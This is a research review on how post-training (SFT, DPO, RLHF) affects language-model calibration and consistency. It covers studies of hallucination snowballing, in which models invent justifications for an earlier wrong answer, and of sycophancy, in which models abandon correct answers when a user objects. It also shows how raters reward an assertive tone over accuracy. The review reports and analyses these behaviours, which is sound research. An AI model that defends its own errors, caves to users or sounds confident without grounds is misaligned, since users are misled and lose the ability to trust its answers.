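To see which stage of training harms calibration, the Apple team compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The base and SFT versions were trained with log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. DPO's loss is not a proper scoring rule for the model's answers, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after DPO, though it doesn't rule it out.

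A hypothetical case shows how DPO can undo calibration even when every preference is correct. On some type of question, a model can't tell answers A and B apart and gives each 50%. In fact A is right 70% of the time. SFT on the right answers would move A to 70%, where the log loss is lowest. Now turn the same questions into pairs with the right answer as the chosen one, so that A wins 70% of the pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when

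$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

The result depends on $\beta$, the strength of the tie to the starting model:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A at the lowest DPO loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model would be almost certain of an answer that is wrong three times in ten. Training that stops early would move the model toward that near-certainty without reaching it. A large $\beta$ can also leave the model overconfident. If the starting model already gave A its correct 70%, DPO with $\beta$ at 1 would raise it to 84%, because the pairs repeat evidence already reflected in the 70%.

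*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, DPO ($\beta = 0.05$) and reinforcement learning, and only SFT gave well-calibrated confidence. The rejected answers for DPO were random wrong labels or empty strings, so raters' preference for firm answers could not have caused the overconfidence. The experiment doesn't show how much human preferences would add to it.

### Underconfidence in step-by-step mathematics

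Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were instead underconfident. If 30 of 50 sampled solutions to a problem end in 42 and the other 20 end in many different wrong answers, the sampled confidence in 42 is 0.6. On GSM8K, however, the most common answer was almost always right, so the confidence should have been close to 1.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, base models are miscalibrated when they work through a long calculation before answering because they can't predict how it will end before starting it, and so can't make the adjustment that log loss rewards. The same models were calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

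Whether 60% is underconfident depends on how one uses the model. Someone who takes a vote among 50 solutions can be more than 60% confident in the winning answer. For someone who asks once, 60% is about right, because the model will answer 42 only 60% of the time.

Assistants that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. The theory therefore does not cover models that write out their reasoning.

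### Six pairs of models and the chat template

The Apple experiments used repeated sampling. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar gap with token probabilities. They took six pairs of base and instruct models, the latter being versions that developers have turned into assistants, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The test was MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. They ran each instruct model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the format that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. The averages over the six pairs are:

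| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruct model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruct model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning added 3.7 percentage points of accuracy and 13.1 points of calibration error, and the template added another 2.7 points of error. The increase in error varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, the larger Llama model's error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, but the smaller Gemma model's rose from 0.062 to 0.384. Because the instruct models had been through several kinds of training, the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

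The claim in the paper's title comes from a different experiment. The researchers showed a model a question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They tested all four options this way, including those the model would not have picked. On MMLU, "own responses" therefore means answers that the researchers placed in the assistant's turn.

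Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn than in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Only one of the four options can be right, but average confidence summed over all four was 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. If the models were simply agreeing with the user, one would expect higher confidence in the user's turn.

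Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret this as an "ownership bias" and suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This did lower the calibration error. But three of every four options on MMLU are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will reduce the error of an overconfident model, whether or not the model gets better at spotting mistakes. The prompts also differed in more than the position of the answer. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and that wording may account for part of the gap. (A later section covers stated confidence after RLHF.)

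### Whether SFT alone does harm

If a proper loss preserves calibration, SFT should be safe, since it uses the same loss as pretraining. Two groups found that it isn't.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two instruction datasets. Alpaca contains examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. The researchers cut both datasets to the same size and measured token probabilities on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did, and more passes through the data generally made calibration worse. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration worsened with further passes. When the researchers trained only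 a LoRA adapter, calibration worsened only slightly, often by around 0.001 between passes.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found overconfidence after SFT and tested a remedy. Ordinary SFT sets a target of 100% for the token in the example and zero for every other token. When the model sees the example again, it can always reduce the loss by becoming more certain. Label smoothing takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

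$$\text{target}(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k = \text{example token}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the targets are 0.925 for the example token and 0.025 for each of the others, and going beyond 0.925 now raises the loss. Huang and colleagues report these calibration errors on MMLU, with plain SFT before the arrow and smoothed SFT after it:

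| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that smoothing lowered the error for every combination of model and dataset tested.

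However, the smoothed loss is no longer proper. If "Canberra" appears in 80% of texts, the loss in the four-token example is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 74.5%. Smoothing builds in some underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that SFT would otherwise cause, so it can only help where a model would become overconfident. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues also found that the smaller LLaMA3 models gained much less from smoothing. They explain that a model with a large vocabulary and a narrow final layer can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident.

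The SFT version of Mistral-7B, the SFT run in *Know When You're Wrong*, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) support the other side. The 2026 paper fine-tuned models on the single token that states a decision. This reduced calibration error to around 7% on CSQA, a commonsense test, and about 4% on a content-moderation task, and calibration also improved on data unlike the training set. Models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, were 3% more accurate on average but still made most of their predictions with close to 100% confidence.

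The choice of confidence measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Zhu's and Huang's teams used token probabilities and found harm, while Nakkiran's team used repeated sampling and found little harm. But the decision-token study also used token probabilities, and its SFT models improved. The multiple-choice format can't be the cause either, since CSQA is also multiple choice.

The training data and the starting point explain more. The models in the decision-token study were already overconfident, so they had room to improve, and they were trained on correct answers to the kind of question used in the test. The studies that found harm started with base models, trained them on general instructions and tested them on exam questions. Log loss rewards calibration only on text like the training text, and only while the loss on new text is still falling. Nakkiran and colleagues make this point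 about image classifiers, which are often overconfident because developers keep training them for accuracy after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Several passes through a small, repetitive set of instructions could make a language model overconfident in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' results with extra passes and with LoRA fit this explanation, as do the poor results from training Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on Alpaca. Gemma2-2B fits less well, because its error was about 0.34 or 0.35 on all three datasets.

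The task matters as well. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well token probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where zero means no better than chance. After one pass of SFT the score rose from 0.06 to 0.36 on SQuAD, a reading test, but stayed near zero on GSM8K. (Like AUC, this scale measures ranking, not calibration.)

SFT seems to preserve calibration when the training examples resemble the questions and training stops before the model overfits, and to harm it otherwise. The Mistral comparison shows only that DPO did more harm than SFT, so SFT may have done some too. Scoring the same model by both token probability and repeated sampling after every pass through the data could show how much the results depend on the measure of calibration.

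Zhu and colleagues also report that RLHF did no significant further harm to calibration, which seems to contradict the results for DPO. But they trained only a LoRA adapter at that stage, used rankings by GPT-4, and started from a model whose calibration had already worsened after training on Alpaca, so their result is weak evidence that preference training is harmless in general.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

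Researchers noticed the effect of RLHF on calibration several years before they had a theory to explain it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, even those from TruthfulQA. A version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the same contrast before and after post-training and became a standard reference for the claim that RLHF harms calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question and that its chat version was more sensitive to rewording, a finding the next section discusses.

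Kadavath and colleagues also found a simple repair. One raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 76%, and 99% becomes 86%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations.

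The earlier formula for DPO suggests that a single temperature can restore calibration if the starting model is calibrated and the preferences follow the same odds as its probabilities. Preference training then multiplies the logarithm of the odds between any two answers by $1 + 1/\beta$, and a temperature of $1 + 1/\beta$ reverses this exactly. In the example where DPO with $\beta$ at 1 turned 70% into 84%, a temperature of 2 brings back 70%. If preferences also reward length, tone or particular subjects, the distortion differs from question to question and no single temperature can remove it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

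For newer models, a temperature fitted to one model and one type of question may well still help, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes researchers using this method on language models. A universal value like 2.5 is less likely to work, because calibration errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.38 among the six instruct models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested with a plain prompt. The assistant that the Apple team found underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct would need a temperature below 1 for the first and above 1 for the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single temperature can't correct errors that vary by domain and has to be refitted when the questions change.

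The repair is also harder to apply to free text than to a choice between letters. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) varied the sampling temperature in tasks where the outputs should follow a set distribution. For most models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above it. Even the best temperature didn't work as well as fine-tuning. Matching a set distribution is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy, but sampling whole answers at a temperature of 2.5 would cause the same collapse.

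## Consistency within and between answers

Raising the temperature makes a model's repeated answers disagree more often. Agreement between repeated answers is one of four kinds of consistency, and a model can have some kinds without the others:

- An answer is consistent within itself if its later sentences fit its earlier ones. One that names Sydney as Australia's capital and then places the capital's parliament in Canberra is not.
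- Repeated answers are consistent if the same question, in the same words, gets the same answer each time. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai were not.
- Answers are consistent across rewordings if "What is Australia's capital?" and "Which city is the capital of Australia?" get the same reply.
- A model is consistent under objection if it keeps its answer when the user disputes it.

An answer can be consistent in all four ways and still be false. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital every time it is asked, however the question is worded, keep that answer when a user objects, and say that the national parliament is in Sydney.

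### Errors that later text defends

Next-token training directly favours consistency within an answer, because the model predicts each token from the preceding text, including what it has just written. In most writing, an explanation that follows "No" supports "No", so log loss rewards a model for continuing that way. Even if the "No" was a mistake, the most likely continuation is an argument for it.

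In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of them, and the correct answer was again always no. A transformer can do only limited computation before each token, too little to work out hard questions of this kind before the first word. Even so, GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way.

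Every wrong answer came with a justification. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about the justification alone, in a new session. If the new answer contradicted the earlier claim, as GPT-4's did for the factor 13, they counted the claim as a "snowballed" hallucination, meaning one produced to fit an earlier error.

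For the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama-2-70B-chat and reran the tests on the OpenAI models. The averages over the three sets are:

| Model | Wrong answers | Own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT), spring 2023 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

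Rejection rates varied widely around these averages. In 2023 ChatGPT rejected 97% of its false claims about flights but only 37% of those about primes. The prime number results are also the weakest evidence, because "no" is the correct answer whenever the question is whether a prime is divisible by a proposed factor. A model biased towards "no" would get the original question wrong and then pass the check, even if it had no information about the number. GPT-4 may have had this bias in March 2024, when it classified 494 of the 500 primes as composite. The bias can't explain the results for flights and senators, where the wrong answer was "yes" and the model had to answer "no" to reject its claim.

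Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to exposure bias. In training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. They add that published text seldom includes its author's abandoned drafts, so models see few examples of a writer noticing an error partway through and going back.

Sampling at higher temperatures barely changed the results. Asking the models to think step by step, so that the reasoning came before the answer, cut the average error rate to 9% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, but did not help Llama-2-70B-chat. Even with this prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were wrong more than half the time on questions that combined three problems, and over 65% of those errors snowballed.

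### Later tests of snowballing

A model could often answer these questions by working through them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, looked at obscure facts instead. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three instruction-tuned models and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models did not correct themselves in any of the 111. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

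A different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one. With it, 61% of the continuations had no later errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked the original question again on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases. So on these questions the models were not failing to give an answer they could otherwise produce. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because Zhang and colleagues asked about the supporting claim, not the original question, and a model can identify a detail as false even when it can't answer the original question correctly.

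The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% probably overstates the effect of the first error. Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which further claims followed a wrong fact, so the originals were bound to contain many later errors, and almost any new continuation would contain fewer.

Their paper also shows how strongly earlier text influences base models. The researchers planted a false statement, such as Sydney being Australia's capital, in a text of 31 lines and then asked about it. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood 95.5% of the time, mostly on facts it had answered correctly without the text. Some of this repetition came from worked examples in the prompt, which had shown the models that they should answer from the text. But Mamba-2.8B, which was trained on the same corpus but has a different architecture, repeated the falsehood only 76.3% of the time. The influence of earlier text therefore depends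 on the architecture as well as the training objective.

In long answers, false claims tend to follow one another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% for the smallest model to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter one. After an unsupported claim, the chance was roughly 80% for the smallest model (1.08 times as high) and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter one (1.71 times as high). Part of this could reflect hard passages, where several claims in a row are difficult. However, the pattern persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which removes some of the difference between easy and hard topics.

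The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, in the ordinary sense of "reliable". On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was far more accurate than the smallest one throughout an answer, although its error rate rose faster. The larger model's error rate was 11% at the start of an answer and, by the paper's estimate of the relative rise, about 28% at the end. The smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%, by the same estimate.

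Errors can also become harder to spot as other text builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes a financial analysis pipeline in which four AI agents worked in sequence, turning raw figures into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the fourth.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Chakrabarti found that asking again catches such errors less well once an answer has already gone wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run.

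Training can also make repeated answers agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two samples agree with a probability of

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

Suppose further training sharpens these probabilities by squaring them and rescaling them to add up to one. Preference training does this if $\beta$ is 1 and the preferences follow the same odds as the starting model. Squaring the probabilities a second time corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1/3.

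| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 38% |
| Squared once | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 50% |
| Squared twice | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 76% |

If the second answer is correct, its probability falls from 0.30 to about 0.24, and then to 0.11. A user who asks twice is less likely to get the correct answer, even though the two responses are more likely to match.

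Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is right, so its overall effect depends on how often that happens. If the starting model is calibrated, then over many questions of this kind the first answer is right 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. A single sample is right 38% of the time, and two samples also agree 38% of the time. After one squaring, a sample is right 42% of the time and two samples agree 50% of the time. After two squarings, accuracy is 47% and agreement is 76%. Agreement rises much faster than accuracy, so a user who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust the sharpened model too much.

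True answers seem to lose out like this often. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the instruct models' hallucinations, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to an answer. The share rose with model size. Larger models make fewer errors from ignorance, which alone would raise the share, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they fail to use more of what they know.

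### Sensitivity to rewording

*Mapping from Meaning* measured how much the wording of a question affects the replies of the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of the datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected 12 replies per question, either all to one wording or spread over as many as six paraphrases. They represented the replies as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and calculated what share of the spread came from differences between wordings.

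With two wordings and six replies to each, this share should be about 16.7% for a model that ignores wording, because small samples differ by chance. The researchers also measured how well a low spread picked out right answers, using AUC:

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Spread due to wording, TriviaQA | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Spread due to wording, Natural Questions | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| AUC with one wording, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.792 |
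| AUC with six wordings, TriviaQA | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| AUC with one wording, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| AUC with six wordings, Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model. It helped the chat model a good deal, though not enough to catch up.

The paper suggests that post-training makes models overfit to particular wordings. Sharpening could produce the same pattern without any new sensitivity to wording. Suppose a base model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to another, and otherwise answers "Sydney". Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 changes these figures to 69% and 31%, and the share of the variance due to wording rises from 4% to 15%. With extreme sharpening, the model would always answer "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to the other, so repeating either wording would never reveal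 the conflict.

The evidence is modest. It comes from one pair of small models released in 2023, and the base model was also clearly sensitive to wording. With six wordings, the two models' shares differed by only about one percentage point.

### Answers that change under objection

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user, for example by dropping a correct answer because the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged the answers of a Qwen model and a Llama model with bare doubt, appeals to authority and appeals to emotion. The models abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively, but corrected a wrong first answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

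This gap doesn't by itself show that the models favor wrong answers. A question usually has more wrong answers than right ones, so even a model that switched at random would be more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The effect is still bad for the user. If a model with the first pair of rates started out 70% accurate, challenging every answer would reduce its accuracy to at most 44%. Doing so would raise accuracy only if the model had started below about 23%.

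Larger models vary widely in how often they change an answer when a user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Their main test asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, a question without an agreed right answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user only voiced mild doubt, the difference was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 13 points after the opposing opinion and 22 after the doubt. Neither objection moved Claude Opus 5. A ranking of models by sycophancy therefore depends on the wording of the objection.

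An objection has less effect on a model's verdict when its repeated answers agree. The effect was nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated verdicts were clearly split than on those where all 21 agreed. But even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times, it changed that verdict 17.5 points more often after an objection than in the control.

In a second test, on arithmetic, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model was correcting itself or giving in to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when the user did not object, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user offered the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.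 A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so the results may differ when models work through a problem before they reply.

Consistency within an answer can also make a model less likely to change it when a user objects. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation of a correct result as its own earlier answer, objections raised the rate at which it changed the result by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when it was given the result alone. A derivation with a planted mistake had a similar effect when the user disputed a wrong result, although the model still found the mistake in 57% of replies to one kind of objection and 38% of replies to another. These findings come from a small set of problems, and a follow-up on new problems did not clearly show the effect for correct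 derivations.

It is less clear which stage of training makes models side with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from preference pairs in which one model wrote the chosen answer and another wrote the rejected one. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. So preference pairs could make a model more sycophantic even when their subject matter was neutral.

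*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead found that models sided with the user at high rates before DPO began. It used 2,000 posts by people who had asked an online community whether they were in the wrong and been told they were. OLMo 3 7B sided with the poster in 88.4% of cases after SFT and 90.6% after DPO. For Tülu 3 8B, another open model, the figures were 95.2% and 99.1%. A rate of 88% cannot double, so the two findings can both be right about the behaviour they measured. Siding with someone who describes a quarrel also differs from dropping a correct fact under challenge, and DPO may affect the two differently.

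## Human raters and assertive answers

Preference training makes a model write more of what raters choose, so its effect depends on what raters notice. If raters caught and penalized every false claim, a firm tone would not improve a wrong answer's rating. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having models answer in different tones. They then compared the errors they found themselves with those that paid raters reported.

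### Which errors lower a quality score

Their first experiment looked at how much a single quality score reflects particular errors. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, descriptions of Amazon products and answers to how-to questions. The responses came from two open models, Falcon 40B and MPT 30B, and two sizes of Command, a model from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Including human-written reference texts, there were 900 outputs.

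One group of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored each output from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought mattered. A separate group reported whether it contained any of ten errors:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- behaviour beyond the scope of a chatbot, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
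- factual error
- inconsistency with the information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors with Lasso regression, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each error's weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

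Raters may mark an output down for an error even when Lasso gives that error a weight of zero. In the usual form of Lasso, with the penalty the researchers chose, an error present in 1% of outputs would have to lower the rating by about one point to get any weight, and harmful content and bad grammar were rarer than that. But Lasso shrinks the weights of rarer errors more, so shrinkage can't explain why factual errors, which workers reported in about 6% of outputs, counted for less than refusals, which they reported in about 2%.

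The low weight for factual errors may mean that the people who scored quality didn't care much about false claims, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because it uses only the errors that workers reported.

Workers also seemed to judge errors by their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers scored it below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Showing an output with the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims false, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these outputs.

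### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. They told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, or to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Other prompts asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for complex, technical language. Baseline prompts had no added instruction. The same four models and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat produced 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of workers scored quality, reported errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

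The instructions could change how many errors the models really made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. These are the shares of outputs with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Version | Reported by workers | Found by the researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
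| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.)

Workers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers found in cautious outputs, about a fifth as many in baseline outputs, and less than a tenth as many in assertive outputs. The gap between workers' and researchers' reports of inconsistency also grew with assertiveness, from 6.0 points for cautious outputs to 10.3 at baseline and 16.7 for assertive ones.

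The gaps in percentage points overstate the effect of tone, because the assertive outputs had more errors to miss. If workers had always reported 21% of the researchers' count, the gap would still have grown from about 10 points for cautious outputs to 19 for assertive ones. The workers' own counts are better evidence, because workers reported less than a third as many factual errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while the researchers counted nearly twice as many. Workers also reported fewer errors in more assertive outputs when the researchers grouped the outputs by rated assertiveness instead of by instruction.

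The researchers checked few outputs. Their percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 baseline outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the cautious and assertive outputs about one time in ten. The workers' counts cover several times as many outputs, so the evidence that people report fewer errors in assertive text is stronger than the evidence that assertive text contains more errors.

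The result on complexity also calls for caution. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex outputs than in simple ones, which would give readers some reason to trust technical language. But the complex outputs beat the baseline by what looks like a single error (11 in 59 against 12 in 59), and the workers' counts of factual errors hardly changed with complexity.

The cautious outputs also differed in more than tone. They tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked the larger Command model how to make sloe gin under the cautious instruction, the model replied that it didn't know much about that, explained ordinary gin instead and recommended a recipe website. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe. Someone who wanted to make sloe gin would have good reason to prefer the recipe, whatever its tone. The cautious instruction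 also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Even so, workers most likely took an unsure tone as a sign of error. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than at baseline, while the researchers found fewer, and a difference in content can't easily explain that mismatch.

### Assertiveness and perceived quality

Rated assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and rated complexity at 0.53. The two ratings overlap, since raters tended to rate simple outputs as less assertive. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly above the baseline, while cautious outputs scored lowest and fell below the baseline by a larger margin.

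Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell the direction of the influence, because people may also see a good answer as an assertive one. Their question makes this more likely, since it appeared under the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the response was. A well-argued answer could therefore get a high assertiveness rating without overstating anything. Refusals may also account for some of the correlation, since they were common among cautious outputs and lowered quality ratings more than any other error.

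For training, the direction may not matter much. A model trained to score well with such raters can gain by sounding more assertive even if assertiveness was originally only a by-product of quality. (The next section covers what reward models learn from human judgements.)

### Why the Llama 2 comparison is preliminary

The researchers also looked for this effect in Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF. At any given quality score, its outputs were more assertive than those of the other models. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality.

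The comparison is weak evidence because nobody compared Llama 2 with itself before RLHF. Llama 2 and the larger Command model differ in size, developer and training data. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so both models were trained on human judgements, but in different ways. The prompts differed too. Llama 2 ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, Falcon received the bare prompt, and Cohere did not disclose Command's template.

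Llama 2 was not always assertive, either. Without a tone instruction, it answered the question about sloe gin with a warning that making the gin might be illegal in some places. The tone instructions changed its answers more than they changed Command's, which could mean that RLHF had made it better at following requests about style.

High scores for quality also didn't require an assertive tone. The larger Command model was the least assertive for its quality, yet workers gave it the highest average score in this experiment, 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for Llama 2.

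A better test would measure tone in successive versions of one model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared successive versions but measured token probability instead of tone. In the Tülu 3 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of wrong answers given with very high probability was about 0.28% for the base model, 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. SFT brought the largest proportional increase, so preference training was not the only cause. Readers don't see token probabilities, and a model can word an answer cautiously while giving it a high probability, so these figures don't show whether RLHF makes answers sound more assertive.

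### Later studies with other raters

An experiment can avoid the main weakness of the 2023 design by keeping the content fixed and changing only the tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one picture with a moral scenario, a model's verdict and its explanation. Some explanations contained a planted flaw. The researchers changed the tone by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely", and asked workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The share who said yes was 50.4% for hedged explanations, 47.0% for neutral ones and 40.5% for confident ones.

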